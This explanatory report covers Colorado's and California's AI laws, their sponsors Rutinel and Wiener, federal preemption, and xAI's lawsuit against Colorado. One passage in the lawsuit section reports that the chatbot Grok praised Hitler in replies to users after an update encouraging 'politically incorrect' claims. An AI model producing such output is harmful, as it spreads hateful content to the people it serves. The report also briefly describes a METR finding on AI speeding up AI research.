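# Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener and the attempt to carry state AI laws into Congress

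## Two state legislators elected to Congress

Democrats Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California won seats in the US House of Representatives in November 2026. Both came from state legislatures, where each had sponsored a prominent law on artificial intelligence. Colorado's law, passed in 2024, dealt with companies that use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, while California's, passed in 2025, dealt with the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's governor had vetoed Wiener's first, more ambitious bill, and Colorado replaced its law before anyone had enforced it.

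The two men take office in January 2027, when the 120th Congress convenes with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Until then, they are representatives-elect who can attend orientation and hire staff but cannot introduce or vote on bills.

### Wiener and Rutinel

According to the unofficial website California Compute, Wiener worked as a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, then sat on the city's Board of Supervisors from 2011 to 2016 before moving to the state Senate. He made his name there on housing, but he took up technology early. In 2018, after the Trump administration dropped the federal rules on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike), Wiener passed a California version. He described it to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, as a "brutal fight" against the telecom and cable companies.

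Wiener was the lead sponsor of two California AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. Wiener began his run for Congress in October 2025. At the time, the incumbent, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, had not yet said whether she would run again, Broadband Breakfast noted in *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025). Pelosi had publicly objected to SB 1047 before it reached Newsom, KQED reported, and in the 2026 race she endorsed Wiener's Democratic opponent.

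Rutinel, 31, was a state representative from the suburbs north of Denver. He unseated the Republican Gabe Evans in Colorado's 8th District, one of the most closely contested in the country, as Scripps News reported in *Democrat Manny Rutinel flips competitive Colorado 8th District* (2026).

Rutinel had a smaller part in the Colorado law, SB 24-205, than Wiener had in the California ones. He helped carry a bill that another legislator had designed, while Wiener spent two years as the public face of his own. The word "sponsor" can hide this difference because a Colorado bill has sponsors in both chambers. SB 24-205 started in the state Senate with Robert Rodriguez, now the majority leader. *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) calls him the law's architect. Rutinel and a fellow representative, Brianna Titone, were the main sponsors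 in the House.

### What they said after the election

Wiener began pressing for federal action within hours of his win. According to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that he had hoped Congress would act decisively before the end of the year, but that this did not seem to be happening. If House Democrats set up a select committee on AI, he wants a seat on it. He called himself only "cautiously optimistic", given how little Congress has done on technology so far.

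Wiener was alarmed by a report published the day before by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and commented, "We need to slow this down." The report was about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems contribute materially to building more capable AI systems, which then do the same. METR estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing the research. Many readers concluded that RSI had arrived, which is reasonable under a loose definition that only requires AI to help meaningfully with its own advancement. Mowshowitz, who is among the most worried writers on the subject, used a stricter definition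 and wrote that "full" RSI was possibly less than a year away.

By 3 December, Wiener was urging the new Congress to take "very strong action" on AI in its first 100 days. He made the call at an Axios event in San Francisco, as Lotz reported in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (2026). His proposals included a block on RSI, a cap on computing power and "a real regulator".

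Rutinel's public record from the same weeks is much thinner. He was one of four new House Democrats from Colorado, and the incoming members arrived at the Capitol for orientation on 9 November. Kim (2026) wrote about the four in *Affordability and accountability will be the focus of Colorado's new Congressional members*, a title that roughly reflects what they wanted voters to hear. On 17 November the celebrity news site TMZ spoke to Rutinel, mainly about being named the best-looking new member, which he laughed off. *Rep.-Elect Manny Rutinel Laughs Off Hottest New Congress Member Title* (TMZ, 2026) describes him as focused on fighting corruption and lowering costs while keeping a wary eye on the rise of AI. That is TMZ's wording, and it doesn't commit him to any particular policy.

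Rutinel's campaign had much the same order of priorities. On his website, Manny for Colorado, he said he would lower costs, stop the immigration agency ICE from "terrorizing our communities" and stand up to President Trump. Donors in the AI debate still took an interest in his race, and Axios, in *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026), linked their interest to his support for AI regulation.

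The two arrived separately with broadly similar aims, but differed greatly in how much they had to say about them. When Wiener looked for partners among state lawmakers in September 2026, he went to Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois. The three called on the leading AI companies to agree on a pace for building more powerful models, with independent verification, until safety research catches up. Wiener's announcement, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), presents them as having written the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. Colorado's law could not be among them because it is a different kind of law.

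### Why states legislated first

Congress has passed little technology regulation in recent decades, and states have grown used to passing their own. California tended to act after a federal bill had failed, as it did on privacy and net neutrality. But in early 2024, Semafor counted more than 400 AI bills in the states and wrote that California might regulate AI before the federal government had tried.

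Party control and voting rules partly explain why California and Colorado acted on AI before Congress. In both states, Democrats held the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature, and a bill can pass each chamber on a simple majority. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), even in late September 2026, when public worry about AI was high, the only step Congress could plausibly have taken before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs of AI.

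The people who wrote and defended the state laws mostly present them as second best to federal law. In May 2025, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that "in an ideal world" Congress would be leading on AI, and that its failure to do so was forcing states to act (Colorado Attorney General, 2025). His statement accompanied a letter from 40 state attorneys general. A year later, Wiener used the same phrase when he told Mission Local he wanted federal standards on AI, privacy and social media. In February 2026, he said SB 53 would make a good national rule, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

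### How a state bill becomes law, and how Congress can displace it

A state bill follows roughly the same path as a federal one. A member introduces it, committees hold hearings and amend it, and the full chamber votes. The other chamber then does the same. Both must pass identical wording, so if the second chamber changes the text, the first has to agree. The bill then goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. In California and Colorado, two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, though this rarely happens.

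SB 1047 started in the California Senate and passed the state Assembly over the objections of Pelosi and others, but Newsom vetoed it. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, reluctantly signed his state's bill. Even after a bill is signed, though, legislators usually set a later date for its duties to begin, and in the meantime they can delay, amend or replace the law, as Colorado's did.

Federal law can also displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. This power rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law prevail where the two conflict. Congress can go further by writing a clause that bars states from regulating a whole field. States may still ask more of companies if Congress sets a minimum standard, but not if it sets a maximum.

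Congress could even preempt the states without regulating anything itself. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, with no federal standard to replace them. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, and in *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) expected that vote to turn attention back to the state legislatures.

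There is a real case for preemption, because a company that sells the same software in fifty states may face fifty sets of rules, and small companies can less easily afford the lawyers. Support for it is not limited to Republicans. Polis, a Democrat, came to support a federal pause on state AI laws within about a year of signing one, as Langehennig notes in *Colorado is pumping the brakes on first-of-its-kind AI regulation*. Wiener, however, told an audience in Washington in February 2026 that states should be free to act while Congress has not, and he called the Republican approach "ham handed", according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026). Since the election he has said that he opposes "broad" preemption, which leaves him some room to bargain over a narrower version.

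### Rules on use and rules on development

Colorado's 2024 law covered how organisations use AI, mainly in "consequential decisions", which have large effects on a person, such as decisions about a job, a loan, housing, insurance or medical care. The law gave duties to developers, which build AI systems, and to deployers, which use them on customers, applicants or workers. For example, a software firm that sells a program for ranking job applications is a developer, and a hospital that uses the program to hire nurses is a deployer. The law was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful different treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and falls on a legally protected group.

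California's SB 53 covers how companies develop AI, regardless of how people later use it. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and addresses catastrophic risk, the chance that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage.

A law of this second kind needs a way to pick out the models it covers, and "most capable" is too vague for a statute. A company has to know before it starts training whether the law will apply. Legislators have therefore used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One such operation is a single addition or multiplication. The count is a total and not a speed, so a slow computer running for a year can reach the same figure as a fast one running for a week. For the main training run, engineers estimate it like this:

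training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 counts the operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model processes the token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶.

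The measure is appealing because a company can calculate it in advance and a regulator can check it. But it only approximates what a model can do. Training methods keep improving, so a later model may fall below the threshold and still outperform an earlier one that was above it.

Rules on the use of AI and rules on its development often cover different companies. A bank that uses a small statistical model to reject borrowers falls under the rules on use, but its model is far below the threshold for the rules on development. A laboratory that trains an enormous model and keeps it for its own researchers falls under the rules on development but not the rules on use. Both apply only in cases such as an employer screening applicants with a product built on a frontier model, and they impose different requirements on the companies involved.

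Langehennig calls Colorado's act the first of its kind in the country, while Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, credits Wiener with the first major state AI safety law. Both are right, because they refer to different categories of law. Responding to criticism of a pro-regulation group's support for his campaign, Wiener said he was the first lawmaker in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation. That claim is too broad, because Colorado's law was enacted 16 months before SB 53.

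The split also exists within California, where the legislature in early 2024 was considering both Wiener's bill on the largest models and a bill on automated decisions. Microsoft and the business software company Workday endorsed the bill on automated decisions. A federal law modelled on SB 53 would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program, and one modelled on Colorado's law would not address the risks Wiener talks about. A federal clause preempting state laws on "artificial intelligence" in general could override both kinds of law.

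### Timeline

- 17 May 2024: Polis signs SB 24-205, Colorado's law on AI in consequential decisions.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- February 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53, at first a bill on AI whistleblowers, as Axios described it in *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban* (2025).
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate, in a session that ran overnight from 30 June, votes 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year moratorium.
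- August 2025: Colorado delays its law to June 2026.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- October 2025: Wiener launches his campaign for Pelosi's seat.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order discouraging state AI laws.
- May 2026: Rodriguez tells fellow Colorado lawmakers that technology companies' money doomed the 2024 law.
- 4 September 2026: Wiener, Bores and Didech call for a pact among AI companies.
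- 3 November 2026: Voters elect Rutinel and Wiener to the House.
- 9 November 2026: New members of the House arrive in Washington for orientation.
- 3 December 2026: Wiener calls for action on AI within the new Congress's first 100 days.

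## Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems

Employers, lenders and landlords use software to score applicants, often without their knowledge. If the software was trained on biased records, it may reject the same groups that biased managers used to reject. Federal and state law already banned much of this discrimination in 2024, but applicants who suspected it had few ways to confirm it. The sponsors of SB 24-205 wanted companies to check their systems for discrimination and to tell people when a system had contributed to a decision against them.

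### Which systems and decisions the act covered

The act was mainly about "high-risk" AI systems, which it defined by what they did, however simple the technology. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The decision had to concern education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Decisions about cost or terms counted as well as approvals and denials, so a program that set a tenant's deposit could be high-risk.

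The phrase "substantial factor" was important because most companies keep a human in charge of decisions, at least nominally. The act covered any AI output that assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome, so a company could not avoid the law by having a manager approve whatever the program recommended.

An earlier draft covered only systems that someone had specifically developed, marketed or modified for such decisions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that a software maker could avoid the law by adding a disclaimer that its tool was not designed to be a primary factor in any decision. Applicants could not challenge the disclaimer because they would never have heard of the tool. CDT pointed to New York City's law on AI in hiring, which covers only tools with a dominant effect on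 the decision. Researchers had found that few companies were carrying out the audits or making the disclosures that law required. CDT asked for a definition that covered any use of AI that could change the outcome, and the final act included one.

The law also defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Perhaps to calm fears that this meant all software, legislators listed 18 technologies that were not high-risk, among them calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers. But the list exempted nothing, because it applied only if the technology did not make, or substantially influence, a consequential decision, and a system that did neither was not high-risk anyway. Two other exclusions did exempt some systems, one for narrow procedural tasks and one for tools that look for patterns in decisions people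 have already made.

### The duty of reasonable care

Developers and deployers both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, and means roughly what a sensible company would do in the same position. A company that took sensible precautions had not necessarily failed in this duty if its system still discriminated. A developer's duty was limited to the uses it had intended and contracted for.

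The act also required companies to take specific steps, such as writing an impact assessment. If the attorney general sued a company that had taken these steps, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

### A rejected rental application

Suppose the act is in force as Polis signed it. A Denver property management company with 80 employees buys a program that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100. The company's staff rarely accept anyone who scores below 60. An applicant scores 48, and the staff reject her.

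The program's maker is the developer under the law, and its duties start before she applies. It must give the property manager documents explaining what the program is for, which uses are known to be harmful, what kind of data it was trained on, how the developer tested it for discrimination, and how staff should use and monitor it. The developer can withhold trade secrets. On its website, it must describe the types of high-risk systems it sells and how it manages the risk of discrimination.

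The property manager is the deployer. It must have a risk management program that sets out who looks for discrimination and how. It must also complete an impact assessment of the scoring program that covers the program's purpose, its input data, the scores it produces, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against that risk. The manager must redo the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Once a year it must also check that the scoring program is not discriminating. It must describe on its website the systems it uses and the information it collects.

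Before deciding on the application, the manager must tell the applicant that it is using an AI system and describe the system in plain language. If it rejects her, it must give her the main reasons, including how much the score contributed, what type of data the program used and where the data came from. She can correct wrong data, such as a court eviction record that belongs to someone with a similar name, and appeal the decision. A human must review the appeal if that is technically feasible.

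This may not get her the apartment. The act sets no deadline for the manager to give its reasons or to hear the appeal, and it doesn't require the manager to keep the apartment empty in the meantime. CDT had asked for the act to require an explanation within 14 days.

If the data is correct but she suspects discrimination, she cannot sue under this act. She can complain to the attorney general, who can demand the manager's impact assessment and the maker's documents. The manager and the maker each have up to 90 days to comply. She can still sue under existing fair housing law, where the manager's statement of reasons might be useful evidence.

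The manager has 90 days to notify the attorney general after discovering that the program has discriminated. If the manager also sends the maker a credible report, the maker has 90 days to warn the attorney general and all its other known customers about the risk. One landlord's discovery could therefore help applicants to many other landlords. BSA (2024), a trade group for business software companies, argued that one customer's discriminatory use of a program would often be irrelevant to the rest, but legislators kept the reporting requirements it had asked them to remove.

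Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees, such as a property manager with 20, could skip the risk management program, the impact assessment, the yearly check and the website statement. To qualify, they had to use the AI system as its developer intended, not train it on their own data, and pass on any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. They still had to notify applicants, give them reasons, and allow corrections and appeals.

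### Exemptions, defences and penalties

The act treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms, and banks if their regulators applied rules at least as strict, including regular audits for discrimination. It did not apply to systems approved by a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration, or to some AI recommendations in health care that took effect only if a provider acted on them. A company that relied on an exemption had to show that it qualified.

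One duty also applied to systems that were not high-risk. Any company offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers, such as a customer service chatbot, had to tell them they were dealing with AI unless this was obvious.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. It made each violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer as a separate violation. A landlord who failed to notify 100 applicants could in theory have owed $2 million.

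A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to follow a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The defence gave companies a reason to look for problems. CDT considered defences like this too generous and doubted that an overstretched attorney general's office would bring many cases. It wanted rejected applicants to be able to sue, but the legislature never gave them that right.

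### Four weeks in the legislature

Rodriguez had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, on matching bills that other states or Congress could copy. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee he was trying to build a "chassis" for basic regulation, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill*. CDT testified that key parts of the Connecticut bill closely followed model legislation from Workday, and that Connecticut's working group had included four industry representatives and nobody from labour or civil rights groups. Workday told The Colorado Sun (2024) that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado.

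Rodriguez introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, and it passed only four weeks later, on 8 May, the last day of the session. Its first committee approved it 3 to 2, along party lines, and The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that most sides agreed that evening that it still needed work. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the dates and votes.

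Legislators rewrote much of the bill before passing it. DataGuidance's *Colorado*, a summary of the bill as introduced, gives a start date of July 2025 and describes duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, including a policy on copyright. The final act set a start date seven months later and dropped those duties, as BSA had asked. District attorneys lost the power to enforce it. The definition of discrimination also became narrower. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), Rodriguez's rewrite of 2 May, required only that a system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment, while the final act required that the system's use result in it.

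Consumer groups also got some of what they wanted. CDT had complained that the bill gave people no explanation after a decision, and the final act gave them one. The act adopted, almost word for word, CDT's proposal that a company send notices directly to consumers, in plain language and in every language it normally does business in.

The Senate passed the bill 23 to 11 on Friday 3 May, and a House committee took it up the next evening. Rutinel, a member of the committee, did much of his visible work on the bill there. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) shows that he presented the bill with Titone, explained one of the two amendments, and moved both amendments and the motion to send the bill on. The committee approved the bill 7 to 4.

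Of the 17 witnesses that evening, one supported the bill as it stood. Eleven wanted amendments, including the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group. The attorney general's department was neutral. The Denver chamber of commerce and Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, opposed the bill. A month later, in Rutinel's press release, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), Forseth praised the act as a framework that promotes "equity and transparency". Rutinel said there that the law would protect workers, tenants and other consumers, and would help stop past discrimination from continuing through "hidden and powerful algorithms".

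By then the Connecticut bill had failed. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had threatened to veto it as the Colorado bill neared its final votes, and Rodriguez had to choose between dropping his bill and making Colorado the only state with such a law. The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reported that Polis's administration wanted him to settle for a task force, but he went ahead with the bill. The House passed it by 41 votes to 22, with about six Democrats against, and the Senate approved the House's changes by 28 to 7 the same day.

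### Polis's letter

Some industry groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, asked Polis to veto the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis, who had founded internet companies before going into politics, signed it on 17 May and sent legislators a letter explaining his reservations. He considered the guardrails, the limits in the final version and the long wait until February 2026 enough for him to sign, and he wanted legislators and companies to use that time to improve the act.

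He was worried partly about cost. He wrote that the act created "a complex compliance regime" with "narrow exceptions for small deployers", as quoted in Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*. He also feared that different rules in each state would hold back innovation and competition, and said he would prefer a federal approach.

Polis also objected that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, while this act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). He asked the legislature to reexamine this.

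This overstates how unusual the act was. US employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination since 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* against job requirements that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no proven link to job performance. The Colorado act's definition of discrimination covered only treatment or impact that was already "unlawful". The act was new in requiring companies to look for discrimination in advance. A company could break this law by skipping an impact assessment, even if its system had never harmed anyone. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver AI start-up Thumper.ai, put the objection better than Polis did by asking whether the state was moving from punishing actual discrimination to policing the risk of it.

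### Were the duties too vague and too costly?

A week after the signing, 16 organisations wrote to Polis that most of their concerns remained unaddressed. Their letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), makes the fair complaint that people in Colorado often had to read Connecticut's amendments to learn what would happen to their own bill a week or two later, because the sponsors were trying to keep the two bills identical. The organisations also argued that existing discrimination law protected people, whatever technology a company used.

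Other critics objected to the law's wording. The Consumer Technology Association called "reasonable care" vague, because precautions that are reasonable now may stop being reasonable as the technology changes. The Colorado Technology Association, a separate group, wrote that nobody seemed to have a good understanding of how the requirements would work in practice.

Rodriguez answered that he had already cut the bill back from "a much broader scope of technologies", and that companies could give their views while the attorney general wrote detailed rules. The bill's text partly supports him. Its lists of what developers had to hand over and what impact assessments had to contain are fairly specific, and a company that worked through them benefited from the presumption. But the bill allowed the attorney general to write rules and did not require it, and the 16 organisations saw that power as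 another source of uncertainty.

The act was less clear about who had to comply. Cerkovnik's company, Thumper.ai, planned to offer large language models, general-purpose systems that customers could use for almost anything. If an employer used one to screen résumés, Thumper.ai would probably not be responsible for any resulting discrimination, as long as it had neither intended nor contracted for that use. But the employer's use would make the system high-risk, and developers of high-risk systems had to give their customers documentation. The act did not clearly settle whether this requirement applied to a developer who had never meant the system for hiring.

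The Colorado Technology Association was right that people could appeal any rejection "simply because it was adverse", without showing any sign of discrimination. Those appeals might have been expensive for an employer with thousands of applicants. The association also pointed out that applicants wouldn't know whether discrimination had occurred. That is a good reason for a broad right of appeal, because a narrower one would require people to prove something they couldn't see.

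The act put fewer duties on small firms that used AI than on small firms that made it. A small clinic or landlord using a bought-in program was exempt from most of the paperwork, an exemption Matt Scherer of CDT thought "way too broad". Small developers had no such exemption, so a five-person start-up selling a hiring tool had the same duties as Microsoft. Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* notes that the act, unlike Colorado's privacy law, set no minimum number of consumers for a company to be covered. The start-up founders who testified against the bill therefore had more to complain about than most of the businesses that would have used their products. How much compliance would have cost them is unknown, because the 16 organisations gave no estimate and the act never took effect.

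Rodriguez soon accepted much of the criticism anyway. On 13 June 2024, less than four weeks after the signing, he joined Polis and Weiser in an open letter to businesses and consumers (State of Colorado, 2024). They acknowledged companies' warnings that a broad definition of AI and the disclosure duties could bring "prohibitively high costs", and promised changes to address them. They proposed to focus on developers and spare smaller companies that merely use AI inside ordinary software, which would have helped small landlords and clinics but not the start-ups. They also wanted to replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact, and the applicant's appeal with a complaint to the attorney general. Under those changes, the applicant in Denver might never have learned that a program had scored her, or had a way to make the property manager look again. They also left open the possibility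 of delaying the start date, and the legislature approved a delay the following year.

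## How Colorado delayed and then replaced its law

In their June 2024 letter, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised companies a lighter law before SB 24-205 was due to start on 1 February 2026, but the legislature took almost two years to write one.

### Two attempts in 2025

Rodriguez introduced his first set of amendments, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, nine days before the end of the regular session. The bill satisfied neither the technology companies nor the consumer groups, and he gave up on it a week later.

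In August, Polis called legislators back for a special session, mainly to close a state budget gap, and put the AI law on the agenda too. Rodriguez's new bill, SB 25B-004, would have replaced most of the 2024 duties with disclosure. It would also have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so someone who won a case could collect the full damages from either company. Technology companies objected, the deal collapsed, and Rodriguez cut the bill so that it only delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the date was the only thing lawmakers could agree on.

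Rutinel was still in the Colorado House for both sessions, but Rodriguez led the negotiations each time.

### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026, less than twelve weeks before the new start date, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Denver to block the law. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. It had four main constitutional grounds:

- The law violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and by favouring some viewpoints over others.
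- It burdened commerce between states and regulated companies outside Colorado, which the Commerce Clause limits.
- Key terms were too vague for a company to know what they required, which violated due process.
- It violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

xAI put most weight on free speech. It argued that building an AI model is itself a form of expression, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The complaint accused Colorado of making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026).

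xAI also described Grok as engaged in a "disinterested pursuit of truth". This is hard to square with Grok's record. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) recalls that in July 2025, shortly after an update that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims, Grok praised Hitler in replies to users, and that Musk has repeatedly had the model adjusted to suit people who want more right-wing answers. But bias doesn't weaken the legal claim, because the First Amendment protects slanted speech as well as neutral speech. If anything, a company that deliberately gives its model a point of view has a better case that the model expresses something.

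A more serious problem for xAI was that the law had little to do with Grok's opinions. The duty of reasonable care applied only to systems used in consequential decisions, and a score of 48 on a rental application is very different from a chatbot's views on race. xAI had a stronger case against the provision on chatbots. The law listed them among the technologies that were not high-risk, but only if the company's usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content, which came closer to a state preference about what a chatbot may say.

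On 24 April the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026), the federal government had never joined a lawsuit against a state AI law before. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump had told the department to look for such cases.

The government argued only that the law violated equal protection. In its press release, the Justice Department objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, and that it exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The exemption, which let companies deliberately consider race or sex to widen a pool of applicants, looks more vulnerable than the requirement to prevent unintentional differences. Congress wrote a rule on unintentional discrimination into employment law in 1991,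 so an argument that such a rule is unconstitutional would seem to threaten federal law as well.

### The pause in enforcement

The court never had to choose between these arguments. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked it to suspend the deadlines and enforcement of the law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April (US District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). His order did not address whether the law was constitutional. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls it a temporary restraining order, which would imply that xAI had persuaded a judge it needed urgent protection, but both sides had asked for the pause.

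Under the agreement, xAI would request a preliminary injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting rules to implement the law or legislation to replace it, according to HR Dive. Companies would not be investigated or penalized for anything they did up to 14 days after the court ruled on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

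Chung wrote that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties", as quoted in MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026). Job applicants and tenants might have disagreed, since they stood to lose the law's protection from 30 June. But Weiser gave up little by agreeing, because legislators were already preparing to replace the law he would have been defending.

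### The replacement

The Colorado AI Policy Work Group had drafted a replacement by March 2026. *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) proposed to repeal and replace the 2024 law, and the final act kept its title. The draft predates xAI's lawsuit, so the lawsuit cannot have prompted it, though the lawsuit may have made legislators less willing to let another session end without a deal.

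The new bill, SB 26-189, moved even faster than the original had. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that it reached the Senate on 1 May and passed there on 7 May. Polis signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that it had broad support from both parties, and the sponsors included seven Republican senators. The first committee vote on the 2024 bill had split along party lines.

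Rutinel was still a state representative, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists him as one of 24 House co-sponsors. His role was smaller than in 2024, because Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon led the bill in the House this time. A co-sponsor doesn't have to negotiate or defend a bill, so Rutinel's co-sponsorship shows that he supported the replacement, but not whether he thought it was better than his own law or only the best one available.

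The new act repeals the 2024 duties only on 1 January 2027, when the new duties take effect. Read literally, the act let the old duties begin on 30 June 2026 and run for six months. Most lawyers' summaries treat the 2024 law as never having taken effect, which is right in practice. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and the court's order protected companies anyway.

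### The two laws compared

The 2026 act covers "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT. It drops the term "high-risk" and mostly drops "artificial intelligence". ADMT is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use in decisions about individuals. The act applies when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

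| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Education, jobs, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same fields, except legal services | Slightly narrowed |
| Link to the decision | Output assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Slightly narrowed |
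| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | No such duty | Dropped |
| Risk management program, impact assessment and yearly check | Deployers, with an exemption for many small ones | No such duty | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | No such duty | Dropped |
| Website statement about systems and risks | Developers and deployers | No such duty | Dropped |
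| Developer's documents for customers | Uses, limits, training data and tests for discrimination | Uses, limits and training data | Narrowed |
| Notice before a decision | Notice to the person, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice is enough | Narrowed |
| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the data used | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of the data on request | Narrowed, with a new deadline |
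| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overturn the decision | Reworded |
| Telling people they are talking to a chatbot | Most companies offering one | A separate 2026 law on chatbots | Moved |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation | Kept, with a grace period |

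Under the replacement law, the property manager could notify the rejected applicant in Denver through a link on its application page, and would then have 30 days to explain what part her score of 48 had played. Nobody would have had to check whether the program discriminated. She could correct a mistaken eviction record, but could not demand a correction of the score itself. She could also ask for a human review, which the manager could refuse if it was not commercially reasonable.

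The change from "technically feasible" to "commercially reasonable" could greatly affect when companies must offer human review. Review is nearly always technically feasible, because a person can reread the file. Under the new wording, a company can argue that review costs too much, and an employer with thousands of rejected applicants has a plausible argument. But the 2026 act specifies in much more detail what a review involves. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the program's output.

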